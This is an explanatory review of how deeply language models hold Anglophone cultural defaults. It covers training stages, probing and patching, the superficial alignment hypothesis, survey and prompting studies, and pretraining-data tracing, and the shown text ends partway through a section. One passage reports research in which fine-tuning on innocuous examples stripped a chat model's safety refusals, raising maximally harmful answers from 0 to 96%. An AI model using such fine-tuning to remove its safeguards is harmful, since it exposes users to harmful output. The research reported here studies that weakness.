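# How deeply large language models hold cultural defaults, and whether fine-tuning can change them

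## What is a cultural default, and what would make one shallow or deep?

Suppose someone asks a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, what a host should do when a guest hands them a wrapped present at a birthday party. Many hosts in the English-speaking world would open it right away, while people in Indonesia generally put it aside for later (the scenario comes from CultureLens, a benchmark that Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) built for *The Culture Within*). A model that replies "open it and thank the guest" is answering as if the party were in a country where hosts open presents right away, even though the question doesn't name a country.

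A cultural default is the culturally specific answer a model gives when the prompt names no country, group or perspective. Having one is not a fault in itself. A model can ask which country the user means or describe several customs, but any direct advice it gives will follow some culture's custom. The concern is that this custom tends to come from the same few English-speaking countries, whoever is asking. Anyone who wants to change that needs to know how deep the default is. It could be a shallow habit that a little extra training replaces, or it could be part of how the model represents social situations, in which case a little training might only hide it.

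A model's cultural default is easy to confuse with its cultural knowledge and its steerability. Cultural knowledge is what the model can state correctly, such as whether Indonesians usually open presents in front of the giver. Steerability is how reliably the model adopts a perspective when the prompt tells it to, such as advising the host to wait before opening a present when the party is in Jakarta. A model can have knowledge of the Indonesian custom and follow it whenever the prompt mentions Indonesia, yet still answer "open it" when the prompt names no place. It can also have that knowledge and fail to apply it. A wrong answer to a question that names no place is therefore weak evidence about the model's cultural knowledge.

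### How training sets the answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Pretraining trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of general text, which sets its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers used in its computations. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably act as an assistant. Given the question about the present, it might continue with a short story about the party.

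Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers pair example prompts with the answers they want and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. To change the gift default this way, they could write several hundred party scenarios that don't mention a country, each with an answer in which the host puts the present aside. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the chosen answer ("put it aside") relative to the rejected one ("open it now"), and measures the change in that ratio against a frozen copy of the starting model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training reinforces the ones that score well with human raters, a model that imitates human raters, or an automatic check.

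All these methods can update every weight in the model or train only a small addition to it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to a large weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights, an adapter of rank 8 trains 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the old default. A small adapter can still change behaviour a lot, so the number of trained weights is a poor guide to the size of the change.

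### How researchers look inside

Between the prompt and the probabilities lies a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta). At each token position the model holds a long vector of numbers, its activations. Every layer computes something from the vectors at this and earlier positions and adds the result to the vector it received:

new vector = old vector + what this layer computed

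This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to give each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Because layers add to the stream, every later layer can use information computed early, such as "this is about Indonesia", unless a layer cancels it, but later layers may not use it.

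Three tools recur in the research. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from the model's activations. To build one for countries, they run many prompts about Indonesia and many about other places, save the activations at some layer, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Activation patching tests whether the activations at a given layer affect the output. Researchers run the model once with Indonesia in the prompt and once without, copy that layer's activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the advice changes. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model runs, to shift the output in a particular way. An obvious candidate is the average "Indonesia" activation minus the average "no country" activation.

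Probes are the easiest of the three methods to run, but they can't show whether a model uses the information they find. A probe may detect "Indonesia" in layer 15 with 99% accuracy even if that information doesn't affect the model's answer about the present. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used synthetic data to show that models can pick up properties incidentally, and that probes can recover these properties even when the task gives no reason to rely on them. Intervening on the model's activations gives a more direct test of use. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues deleted a grammatical property from a model's activations and measured how much worse the model did at its ordinary task. How well a probe could detect the property was a poor predictor of how much deleting it hurt performance.

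A more recent experiment shows how large the gap can be between the features a probe relies on and those that affect a model's answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that uses the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to predict whether a factual statement is true. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network in which only a few of the many features are active at once. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to it. The top 16 features on each list had two in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing an equally sized set that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing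 random features flipped 1%.

That result comes from one model, one probe and one yes-or-no task. The gap also narrowed when the researchers ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half (12% against 8.5%). But the direction of the result agrees with other work. In an image model that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that a probe could read the count accurately from final-layer activations, although patching them changed nothing, and that patching middle-layer activations flipped the answer, although the probe recovered little from them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accordingly urge caution about what the presence of information in a network can prove in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of this kind of research. For cultural defaults, this means that a probe can show where a model might use information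 about the country, but patching or deletion is needed to test whether it does.

### Four senses of "deep"

People who call a default deep can mean at least four things, and each leads to different predictions.

| Sense | Question | A shallow default would | A deep default would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Which layers produce it? | change when one edits only the last layers or the output matrix | change only when the edit reaches earlier layers, where the model works out what the situation is |
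| Origin | Which training stage put it there? | be weak or absent in the base model and appear during post-training | be there in the base model already |
| Persistence | How hard is it to change, and how easily does it return? | give way to a small number of examples and stay away during later, unrelated training | need much more training, or come back after a little |
| Reach | How widely does a change carry beyond what was trained? | give way on greetings and table manners too, after training on gifts alone | give way on gifts and carry on everywhere else |

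The four answers need not agree. A base model's failure to behave like an assistant is deep in origin, because it comes straight from pretraining, yet about a thousand examples are enough to change it, as the experiments below show. The Anglophone default could also come from pretraining and be easy to change, or it could equally be a product of post-training that developers have reinforced so often that it is now hard to change.

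Each sense also has its own measurement problem. Tests of origin need the base model, which may not answer questions, so researchers have to compare the probabilities it assigns to different continuations. A difference between the base and fine-tuned models can then come from the change in format. For persistence, the amount of training needed to remove a default and the amount needed to restore it are separate measurements. According to one theory, fine-tuned models spring back towards what pretraining taught them. If that is right, a default could be easy both to remove and to restore.

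Reach is the hardest to interpret. If training a model on gifts doesn't change its answers about greetings, the model may still assume that the person lives in America, and the training may only override that assumption for gifts. Or the model may never have had a single assumption, only a separate habit for each topic. Both would produce the same outputs, so telling them apart requires measurements inside the model.

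### A worked example with invented numbers

The following model is made up, and far simpler than any real one. Suppose it has two possible answers, "open it now" and "put it aside". The log-odds of the first answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other) are a constant plus a country term:

log-odds of "open it now" = 2 − 3 × (1 if the prompt names Indonesia, otherwise 0)

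A log-odds value x corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−x). When no country is named, the log-odds are +2, so the model outputs "open it now" 88% of the time. Naming Indonesia lowers the log-odds by 3 to −1, which reduces the probability to 27%. This model has an Anglophone default and is also reasonably steerable.

Suppose two teams fine-tune the model so that it stops assuming an Anglophone host. Both runs lower the constant by 3, but the second team's run also deletes the country term. Later, someone tries to restore each model by adding 3 to the constant.

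| | No country named | Indonesia named |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | +2 (88%) | −1 (27%) |
| First run: constant lowered | −1 (27%) | −4 (2%) |
| Second run: constant lowered, country term deleted | −1 (27%) | −1 (27%) |
| First run, then 3 added back | +2 (88%) | −1 (27%) |
| Second run, then 3 added back | +2 (88%) | +2 (88%) |

The two runs changed the model in different ways, although testing only the default gives 27% after both. The first run shifted everything by the same amount, so it kept the model's response to the country. As a side effect, the model now almost never answers "open it now" when Indonesia is named. The second run destroyed the response to the country. Adding 3 back completely undoes the first run, but after the second run it leaves a model that answers "open it now" 88% of the time when Indonesia is named.

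Testing only the Indonesian prompt is misleading in a different way. The second run scores 27% on it both before and after training, so the more destructive run looks like the harmless one. The damage is visible only when both prompts are tested. A probe might not detect it either, because the second model's activations could still contain a readable representation of "Indonesia", with fine-tuning having removed only the connection from that representation to the answer.

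So measuring a change in the default reveals very little about how deep the change went. Researchers also have to check what happens when the prompt names a country, and try to reverse the change. Real models are more complicated than one constant and one country term, and fine-tuning will usually cause a mix of shallow and deep changes.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The debate over how deeply post-training changes a model predates the research on culture. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. On this view, alignment (roughly, the post-training that turns a base model into a helpful assistant) teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If that is right, a small set of good examples should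 be enough to align a model.

They tested this on the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model at the time. The training set had 1,000 prompts with answers, three quarters of them from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and most of the rest written by the researchers. They used no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with commercial systems on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google Bard's in 58%. Adding 30 example conversations to the training set raised the share of excellent replies in multi-turn chats from 45% to 76%. In a side experiment on a smaller model, training on sixteen times as many examples from a single source did not improve the answers. The researchers conceded that their model was less robust than a commercial product, and that an unlucky sample or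 a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer.

The hypothesis allows two opposite predictions about culture. If the choice of whose custom to follow is a sort of format, the model has already learned what Indonesian hosts do, and a few examples should redirect it. But if the default exists because the model has learned much less about Indonesia than about America, a few examples will change how its answers sound without teaching it the missing facts. LIMA's prompts were about general helpfulness, so its results can't show which prediction is right.

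Later work on other skills suggests that the difference between style and substance is real. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned base models on growing numbers of examples and sorted their mistakes by type. On mathematics problems, formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They also found that a model trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples solved 14.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 46.5% for a model trained on 1,000 mathematics examples, yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-style answers 84% of the time. Evaluating cultural fine-tuning by asking a judge which answer sounds better can therefore mislead. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026)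 reports a similar split in a model with about one billion parameters, where a little SFT was enough to teach the form of an answer and subsequent reinforcement learning improved the reasoning.

### How much of alignment is superficial? The 2025 test

These results show that small interventions have large effects, but they do not measure how much of a given model's alignment is shallow. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, using location in the model as the criterion. They define superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from changing only its final output matrix, with every earlier layer frozen. Such a change can affect which token the model chooses next, but not how it combines information from different parts of the prompt.

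The procedure starts from a base model and its aligned counterpart, for example LLaMA2 and LLaMA2-chat. The researchers train a correction to the base model's output matrix so that, given the same text, its next-token probabilities come as close as possible to the aligned model's. (They minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) Because the correction is trained only on the aligned model's output, it should pick up nothing that alignment did not already contain. They then run the base model, the corrected base model and the aligned model on the same tests. The corrected model's improvement over the base model shows how much of the gain from alignment is superficial in their sense.

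| Model | School mathematics, % correct | Share of gain recovered | Truthful and informative answers, % | Share of gain recovered | Most harmful answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4 → 14 → 23 | 53% | 34 → 66 → 68 | 94% | 66 → 0 → 0 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 7 → 23 → 32 | 62% | 23 → 55 → 71 | 67% | 80 → 0 → 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 22 → 28 → 44 | 25% | 33 → 64 → 75 | 74% | 92 → 12 → 6 |
| Qwen-3B | 64 → 67 → 72 | 38% | 40 → 65 → 74 | 74% | 29 → 0 → 0 |

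Each cell with arrows gives scores for the base model, the base model with the corrected output matrix, and the aligned model, in that order; the shares are calculated from unrounded scores. On LLaMA2, the correction recovered the entire gain in safety and on a separate test of toxic language. Chen and colleagues put the average recovery at 58% for mathematics and 78% for truthfulness, although their published scores for the two LLaMA2 models give a figure closer to 80% for truthfulness. Their headline figures cover only LLaMA2. On Mistral, the corrected output matrix recovered only a quarter of the mathematics gain, so the superficial share evidently depends a good deal on the model.

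In one problem where the correction failed, a customer buys three batches of pastries for $204, $160 and $330. With the corrected output matrix, the base model laid out the steps in the aligned model's orderly way and got all three amounts right, but it added them up to $894, while the aligned model reached the correct $694. Base and aligned models differed most over the first ten or so tokens of an answer, where the correction closed almost the whole gap. Later differences were smaller, but the correction closed a smaller share of them. The opening words largely determine whether an answer is a refusal, which is presumably why safety appeared so shallow.

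Whether to open a wrapped present or put it aside is a choice that a few early tokens can settle, and in that respect it looks more like a refusal than like long addition. But giving the right advice for whichever country the prompt names requires combining the country with the situation, and the correction could not add that kind of computation. Even so, a change confined to the output matrix may do more than make the harmless shift of the constant seen in the first run of the invented example. If the last layer's activations carry the country in a simple form, a new output matrix could amplify the country's effect on the answer or remove it. All of this is inference, because Chen and colleagues ran no cultural tests.

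They did run an experiment that resembles adding 3 back. Fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B-chat on a small set of seemingly innocent examples raised its rate of maximally harmful answers from 0 to 96%. Adding a linear correction, extracted beforehand from the original base and aligned models, lowered the rate to 8% with hardly any loss on a test of general knowledge. However, the same type of correction also eliminated harmful answers from the plain base model, which had no safety training to recover. The experiment therefore shows that refusals are easy to install at the output, but not that any safety training survived the fine-tuning. A claim that an old cultural default has "come back" needs the same scrutiny.

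The sharpest criticism of the test comes from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), who see no reason to count only what a linear output layer can reach as superficial. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, they instead measure how much information a pretrained model needs to reach a given score on a task, defined as the length of the shortest program that gets it there. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or adapter weights, and the model itself doesn't count towards the length. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so every program they find gives only an upper limit.

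Some of those limits are strikingly low. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, took the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model, to 72% on the school mathematics problems, from a starting point below 30%. When they retrained only the output layer of the 7-billion-parameter version, as in the 2025 test, the program was longer than the alternatives and the score was worse. Squeezing out the last of the performance was another matter: the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, while after post-training anything beyond 10,000 bits made little difference. (The post-training data included examples for this very benchmark, which may explain part of the drop.)

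The two groups disagree about whether mathematical skill in these models is superficial largely because they measure different senses of depth. Chen and colleagues ask where in the model a change has to happen, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask how little it takes to produce one. Persistence, as used here, covers both how little a change takes and whether it lasts. School mathematics is fairly deep in location, but it takes very little to bring it out to a respectable score. The same could be true of a cultural default. A few hundred examples might shift it, through changes in the middle of the network that no adjustment of the output layer could reproduce.

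## Which defaults do models show, and how far do prompts move them?

Prompts are a natural first test of a cultural default because they don't change the model's weights. If mentioning Jakarta is enough to change a model's advice about the wrapped present, the model can already give the Indonesian answer without fine-tuning. Prompting also works on commercial models whose weights outsiders can't inspect, which is why so much of the evidence on defaults comes from prompting.

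### The default on a map of values

Many studies measure models with surveys that people have already answered. They often use the World Values Survey (WVS), which asks representative samples in about 120 countries and territories the same questions about religion, family, trust and politics. Answers to ten of these questions determine each country's position on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which has two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, centred on religion, family and authority, to secular ones. To place a model on the map, researchers ask it the same ten questions without naming a country and apply the same formula to its answers.

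*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic results of this kind. The preprint was later extended to include GPT-4o. The researchers told five OpenAI models to answer as an average human being and compared the answers with surveys from 107 countries and territories. All five models leaned towards self-expression, and their answers were most like those of English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. On the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models differed more on the map's vertical axis, which runs from traditional to secular values, and showed no trend over time. They therefore shared a lean towards self-expression but not a complete set of Western values.

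Eren, Michalak and colleagues repeated the measurement on five models whose weights anyone can download (*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, 2026). All five landed in one narrow region on the self-expression side, and their differences were small compared with the spread among countries. The models came from American developers (Meta, Google and OpenAI), so the result can't show whether a developer's nationality matters. Nguyen and Ahmad included models from European and Chinese developers, and every model they could place also fell in the self-expressive half (*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, 2026).

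A second survey gives a less uniform result. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede described national cultures by six dimensions, each calculated from four of the 24 questions in his questionnaire. Individualism, for example, is

35 × (mean answer to question 4 − mean answer to question 1) + 35 × (mean answer to question 9 − mean answer to question 6) + a constant

*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) measured the distance between eight models and six countries by adding up the differences on all six dimensions. Five models were nearest the United States, including both from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V3.1 was only 52 points away, an average of less than 9 per dimension. Mistral Large was not close to any of the six countries. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were nearest Iran, but they were also fairly close to India and France, which looks more like middling scores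 than an Iranian default. GPT-4 had been nearest Australia on the Inglehart–Welzel map, so the choice of survey can change which country a model seems to resemble.

### Advice, everyday norms and metaphors

Surveys ask for opinions, but people often ask models for advice. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on behalf of users from ten countries. In one, the eldest child of ageing parents receives a career opportunity abroad. Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared these scores with WVS results for the user's country. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey results. The gap reached 1.85 for Nigeria. For Japan it was −0.43, so the advice was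 more collectivist than the survey results, perhaps because the models' training text describes an older Japan.

The audit matched each dilemma to a single survey item, so it compared advice about an arranged marriage with attitudes to divorce. Its published figures imply that even the advice to American users was about 0.65 points more individualist than American survey answers. Much of the average gap of 0.76 may therefore come from comparing two scales that don't quite match. Comparisons between prompts avoid this problem because they compare one advice score with another.

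Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, looked more directly at whose norms the default resembles. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro how acceptable people find 150 combinations of a behaviour, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, and a situation. The models gave ratings for each of 90 named societies and once with no society named. In three of the four models, the ratings with no society named were closest to the same model's ratings for the United States, and in the fourth, the United States came second. But these ratings were not unusually close to those of real Americans, who ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 surveyed populations.

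Creative writing provides some counter-evidence. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, had a Gemini 3 Flash model write metaphors for five concepts, for one of five named cultures or for none. They converted each metaphor into a vector representing its meaning and compared the averages. For death, the metaphors with no named culture were closer to the American ones than to the Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones. For time, they were closer to the American ones than to the Indian or Brazilian ones. But for success, they were closer to the Japanese ones than to the American ones. For freedom, they were closer to the American ones than to the Indian ones, but closer still to the Brazilian ones. Family showed no significant difference.

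Of the 20 comparisons, six favoured the United States, two favoured another culture and twelve were inconclusive. The two that favoured another culture passed only the loosest significance threshold, which about one in twenty tests will pass by chance. Repeated images also affect the distances. A shattering clay pot appeared in 17 of the 20 Indian metaphors for death, so the Indian average would have been far from almost any varied set. This is a small study of one model, but it gives some reason to doubt that every answer reflects a single American perspective.

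### Naming a country or writing in its language

When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was a person born and living in a given country, the average distance between its answers and that country's survey results fell from 2.42 to 1.57. Across the five models tested, the prompt improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland, which its default answers had nearly matched, rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

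Writing in the local language is a weaker cue in most of the research. The audit of personal advice separated the two cues by posing the dilemmas in English or the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". In English with no country named, the average score was 4.23, which serves as the baseline. Some of the other averages, across all three models, were:

| Country | Local language, no country named | English, country named | Local language, country named |
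|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.50 | 3.52 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.02 | 4.27 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.40 | 4.15 |
| All nine countries outside the US | 3.94 | 3.71 | 3.74 |

Hindi lowered the score by more than a point on its own, but no other language lowered it by more than 0.33. Naming the country lowered individualism by a standardised effect size (the difference in means divided by the spread of scores) of 1.21 in Gemini, 0.61 in GPT-5.4 and 0.55 in Claude. Language alone had smaller effects, at 0.75, 0.32 and 0.39. These estimates are rough because the baseline has only ten answers per model. For Claude, neither effect was clearly different from zero.

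The difference between the last two columns of the table shows the effect of language once the model has been told the country. Using the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, with no clear effect on GPT-5.4. Both shifts are small and come from ten machine-translated dilemmas, so they need replication. If they are confirmed, the cultural effect of a language depends on the model.

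*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), an earlier study using Hofstede's survey, compared the effects of writing prompts in Chinese and naming China. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Across six models, writing in Chinese reduced the total distance from China by 15%, naming China in an English prompt reduced it by 30%, and doing both reduced it by about 22%. GPT-5 and the two DeepSeek models never came within an average of 20 points per dimension of China, whichever cues they received. GPT-4.1 came much closer, and it matched China best when the prompt was in Chinese and didn't name the country. In the six-country study, Luther and Brown told eight models to answer as French people, but all eight ended up closer to the United States than to France.

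The wording of the request matters too. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) put 101 WVS questions to four recent models and compared their answers with those of people in 13 language and country combinations. Using the local language alone made three of the four models slightly less accurate, while adding "I am from [country]" made three slightly more accurate. Asking how someone from that country would answer worked best for three models. For GPT-5.4, it reduced the average gap from 0.343 to 0.270 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left about four fifths of the gap even with the best wording.

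The language of a question generally has a weak effect on the answer, except when the question is about law or public institutions. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports a stable link between the language of a question and the country whose institutions the answer assumes. Answers to English questions were less tied to any single country.

### Stronger prompts, same weights

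Researchers have tried to improve on simply naming a country in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Choenni and Shutova (2025), in *Self-Alignment*, placed five survey questions in the prompt, each with the majority answer from the target country. On 117 questions, Llama3-8B's answers did not always match the majority, and the five examples improved its answers on 73% of them. The examples worked best when their wording resembled the test question, so some of the gain may come from copying the answer to a similar question. This test used English prompts and American values, but the method also helped in other languages and countries, by varying amounts.

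Eren and colleagues automated the search for a good instruction. A second language model proposed instructions, and software kept those that brought the answers closest to the survey results. They then tested the winners on countries they had left out of the search. The table gives the average distance on the Inglehart–Welzel map, using their most successful search method:

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Gemma 3 | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
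|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country | 2.22 | 2.82 | 3.09 | 2.79 | 3.15 |
| "You are a citizen of X" | 0.97 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 1.69 | 1.78 |
| Optimised instruction | 1.35 | 0.82 | 1.50 | 1.37 | 1.36 |

The optimised instruction beat the handwritten one in four of the five models. The test used new countries but the same ten questions as the search, so the gains may not extend to other topics.

A soft prompt is a short series of vectors, instead of words, that researchers insert before the question and adjust until the model gives the answers they want. In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025) used ten such vectors, or 40,960 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. They tried random variations and kept the ones that brought the model closest to a country's Hofstede scores. This reduced the error in 15 of 16 combinations of model and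 country. For Saudi Arabia, the average error per dimension in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 37 to 8 points.

But that comparison used the same survey for the search and the scoring. On WVS measures, which the search did not use, handwritten cultural examples gave the lower error in 9 of the 16 cases. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also improved on a quiz of cultural knowledge, from 26% to 47% on questions about Saudi Arabia. Masoud and colleagues attribute such gains to better use of knowledge already in the weights. A soft prompt might also have helped such a small model follow the quiz format.

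### Do survey answers measure a default at all?

Models' survey answers often shift after trivial changes to the question, which a default ought to survive. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports large changes in models' answers when researchers reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's text instead of its number. Nguyen and Ahmad found that changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the Inglehart–Welzel map, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan.

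They also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question, dividing the variation in one model's answers across repeated runs and rewordings by the variation between models. Noise exceeded signal in 49 of 117 cases (42%). That much noise is a good reason not to rank models by their exact coordinates, but it is weaker evidence against a shared default. The ratio would also be high if every model gave the same Western answer, because the variation between models would be close to zero.

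Missing answers cause another problem. Llama3.1-8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, so Nguyen and Ahmad could not place it on the map. In Wedgwood and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave usable answers to only 79% to 86% of the questions. Masoud and colleagues counted any answer in the wrong format as neutral, so a failure to follow instructions looks like a moderate opinion.

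Multiple choice can also hide a default that appears in free text. On CultureLens, the source of the gift example, Arif and colleagues found that three models favoured Anglophone countries by 22 to 26 points when they wrote freely, against −1 to 11 points when they chose from a list. A list shows the model the local custom, which it would have to come up with itself in free text. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) likewise warns that results from one-word answers may not generalise to longer text.

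Survey results therefore show the direction of a default more reliably than its size. The lean towards self-expression has appeared in models from several developers, and the ratings of everyday norms, which use a different method, also lean towards America. A claim that one model is half a unit more Western than another deserves much less confidence.

### What prompting implies about depth

A successful prompt shows that the model can connect a country to a different answer. In the invented example of the two fine-tuning runs, the country term was this connection and the constant was the default. The prompt's success with Jordan means that GPT-4o's default there did not come from a complete lack of relevant information. It does not show that training would easily remove the default. A prompt changes nothing permanently, so the default's return once the prompt is gone is not evidence of persistence.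 Success also does not show where the default is located, because a prompt enters before the first layer and can affect the computation in every layer.

Wedgwood and colleagues found that asking GPT-5.4 how someone from a given country would answer brought it much closer to human answers on religion, but it remained clearly weak on trust in institutions. Naming a country evidently does not make the model adopt a local perspective equally on every topic.

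Failure is harder to interpret. The model may have learned too little about the country, or it may exaggerate the differences it did learn, as GPT-4o seems to have done with Finland. It may also infer the user's background but not use it, which is the main finding of *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026). Eriksson and colleagues found that models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size, but could not tell whether the models lacked the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out.

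## Do the defaults come from pretraining or from later training?

Prompting can reveal a default, but not which stage of training produced it. The default may come from pretraining, because English dominates the text a model learns from and the model continues a story about an unnamed party the way most English stories would go. It may instead come from post-training, in which a fairly small group of people, or other language models, write the example answers and judge which of two replies is better. Their customs could then become the assistant's.

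Pretraining uses far more text than later training, but the amount of text is a poor guide to how much each stage influences a model. *OLMoTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for finding a model's output in its training data, lists 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining text for the open model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. A middle stage added 34 billion tokens and post-training added 1.6 billion, or about one token in 2,900 of the total. Post-training can still have a large influence because it comes last and directly rewards the way an assistant should answer. LIMA needed only 1,000 post-training examples.

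### Traces in the pretraining text

If Western defaults came only from English text, a model trained on Arabic alone should not have them. For *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) collected 628 sentences from Arabic posts on Twitter/X and blanked out a name, dish, drink or similar item. They then compared the probabilities that 16 models gave to Arab and Western items in the blank. In 250 sentences the context was clearly Arab, as in a post about the writer's Arab cooking. The score is the percentage of Arab–Western pairs in which the model gives the Western item the higher probability, so a model that used the context well would score close to 0.

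Most models scored between 40% and 60% on these sentences, including models pretrained only on Arabic. Several of the Arabic models only fill gaps and were never trained as assistants, so post-training can't explain their scores. The models mainly failed to use the cultural context, since they scored about the same when the sentence gave none. Naous and colleagues describe the result as a preference for Western items, but a model with no preference would score 50%.

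To see what the training text contributed, Naous and colleagues built simple models from six Arabic corpora. Each model predicts a word from the three words before it, so its preferences directly reflect how often word sequences appear in its corpus. The model built from Arabic Wikipedia had the most Western preferences, followed by those built from international news and web pages. Those built from local news and tweets had the least Western preferences. Much of Arabic Wikipedia is about Western subjects, and some Arabic web pages are probably machine translations from English, so text chosen because it is in Arabic can still reflect Western culture.

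OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the OLMo family, allows a more direct check because its pretraining text is public and searchable. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" for 110 cultures. For each food or garment in the completions, they searched the pretraining text for documents that mention it near the culture's name and don't mostly discuss other cultures. They counted an item's association with a culture as memorised if that culture's share of such documents stood out from the rest.

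By this measure, 46% of the foods and 26% of the garments came from memorised associations. Cultures that appear often in the pretraining text had more of these associations, and some rare cultures had none. Where the model lacked them, it gave items that are common everywhere, such as T-shirts, or items from another culture, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour. These prompts name a culture, so they test knowledge and steerability more than the default. But they show that when the model has learned little about a culture, its answers follow the frequencies in the pretraining text.

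That does not mean models copy their cultural judgements from documents. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), Farid, Lin and colleagues traced more than 26,000 answers to moral dilemmas in six languages back to the training data. Only about 3% of the text matched word for word, and the sources and training stages of the matches varied with the language of the answer. A search for exact matches would miss a norm the model had absorbed from thousands of differently worded examples, so the low figure is not evidence against pretraining as the source.

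Farid and colleagues also found that utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences, dominated in five of the six languages. They conclude that similar reasoning emerges from quite different training texts. However, their evidence about reasoning comes from Qwen3.5-27B, while their evidence about training texts comes from OLMo models, the only ones the tracing tool works on.

### Models built in different countries

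Comparing models from different countries looks like a natural experiment on the effect of training text. In *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and a Chinese model, ERNIE Bot, 200 questions about individualism and hierarchy. GPT-4 scored 1.21 on individualism and ERNIE Bot scored −0.89. They attribute the difference to the training corpora. In *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) found that Western models put "Autonomy" first and Chinese models put "Harmony" first, which they attribute to both pretraining and human feedback.

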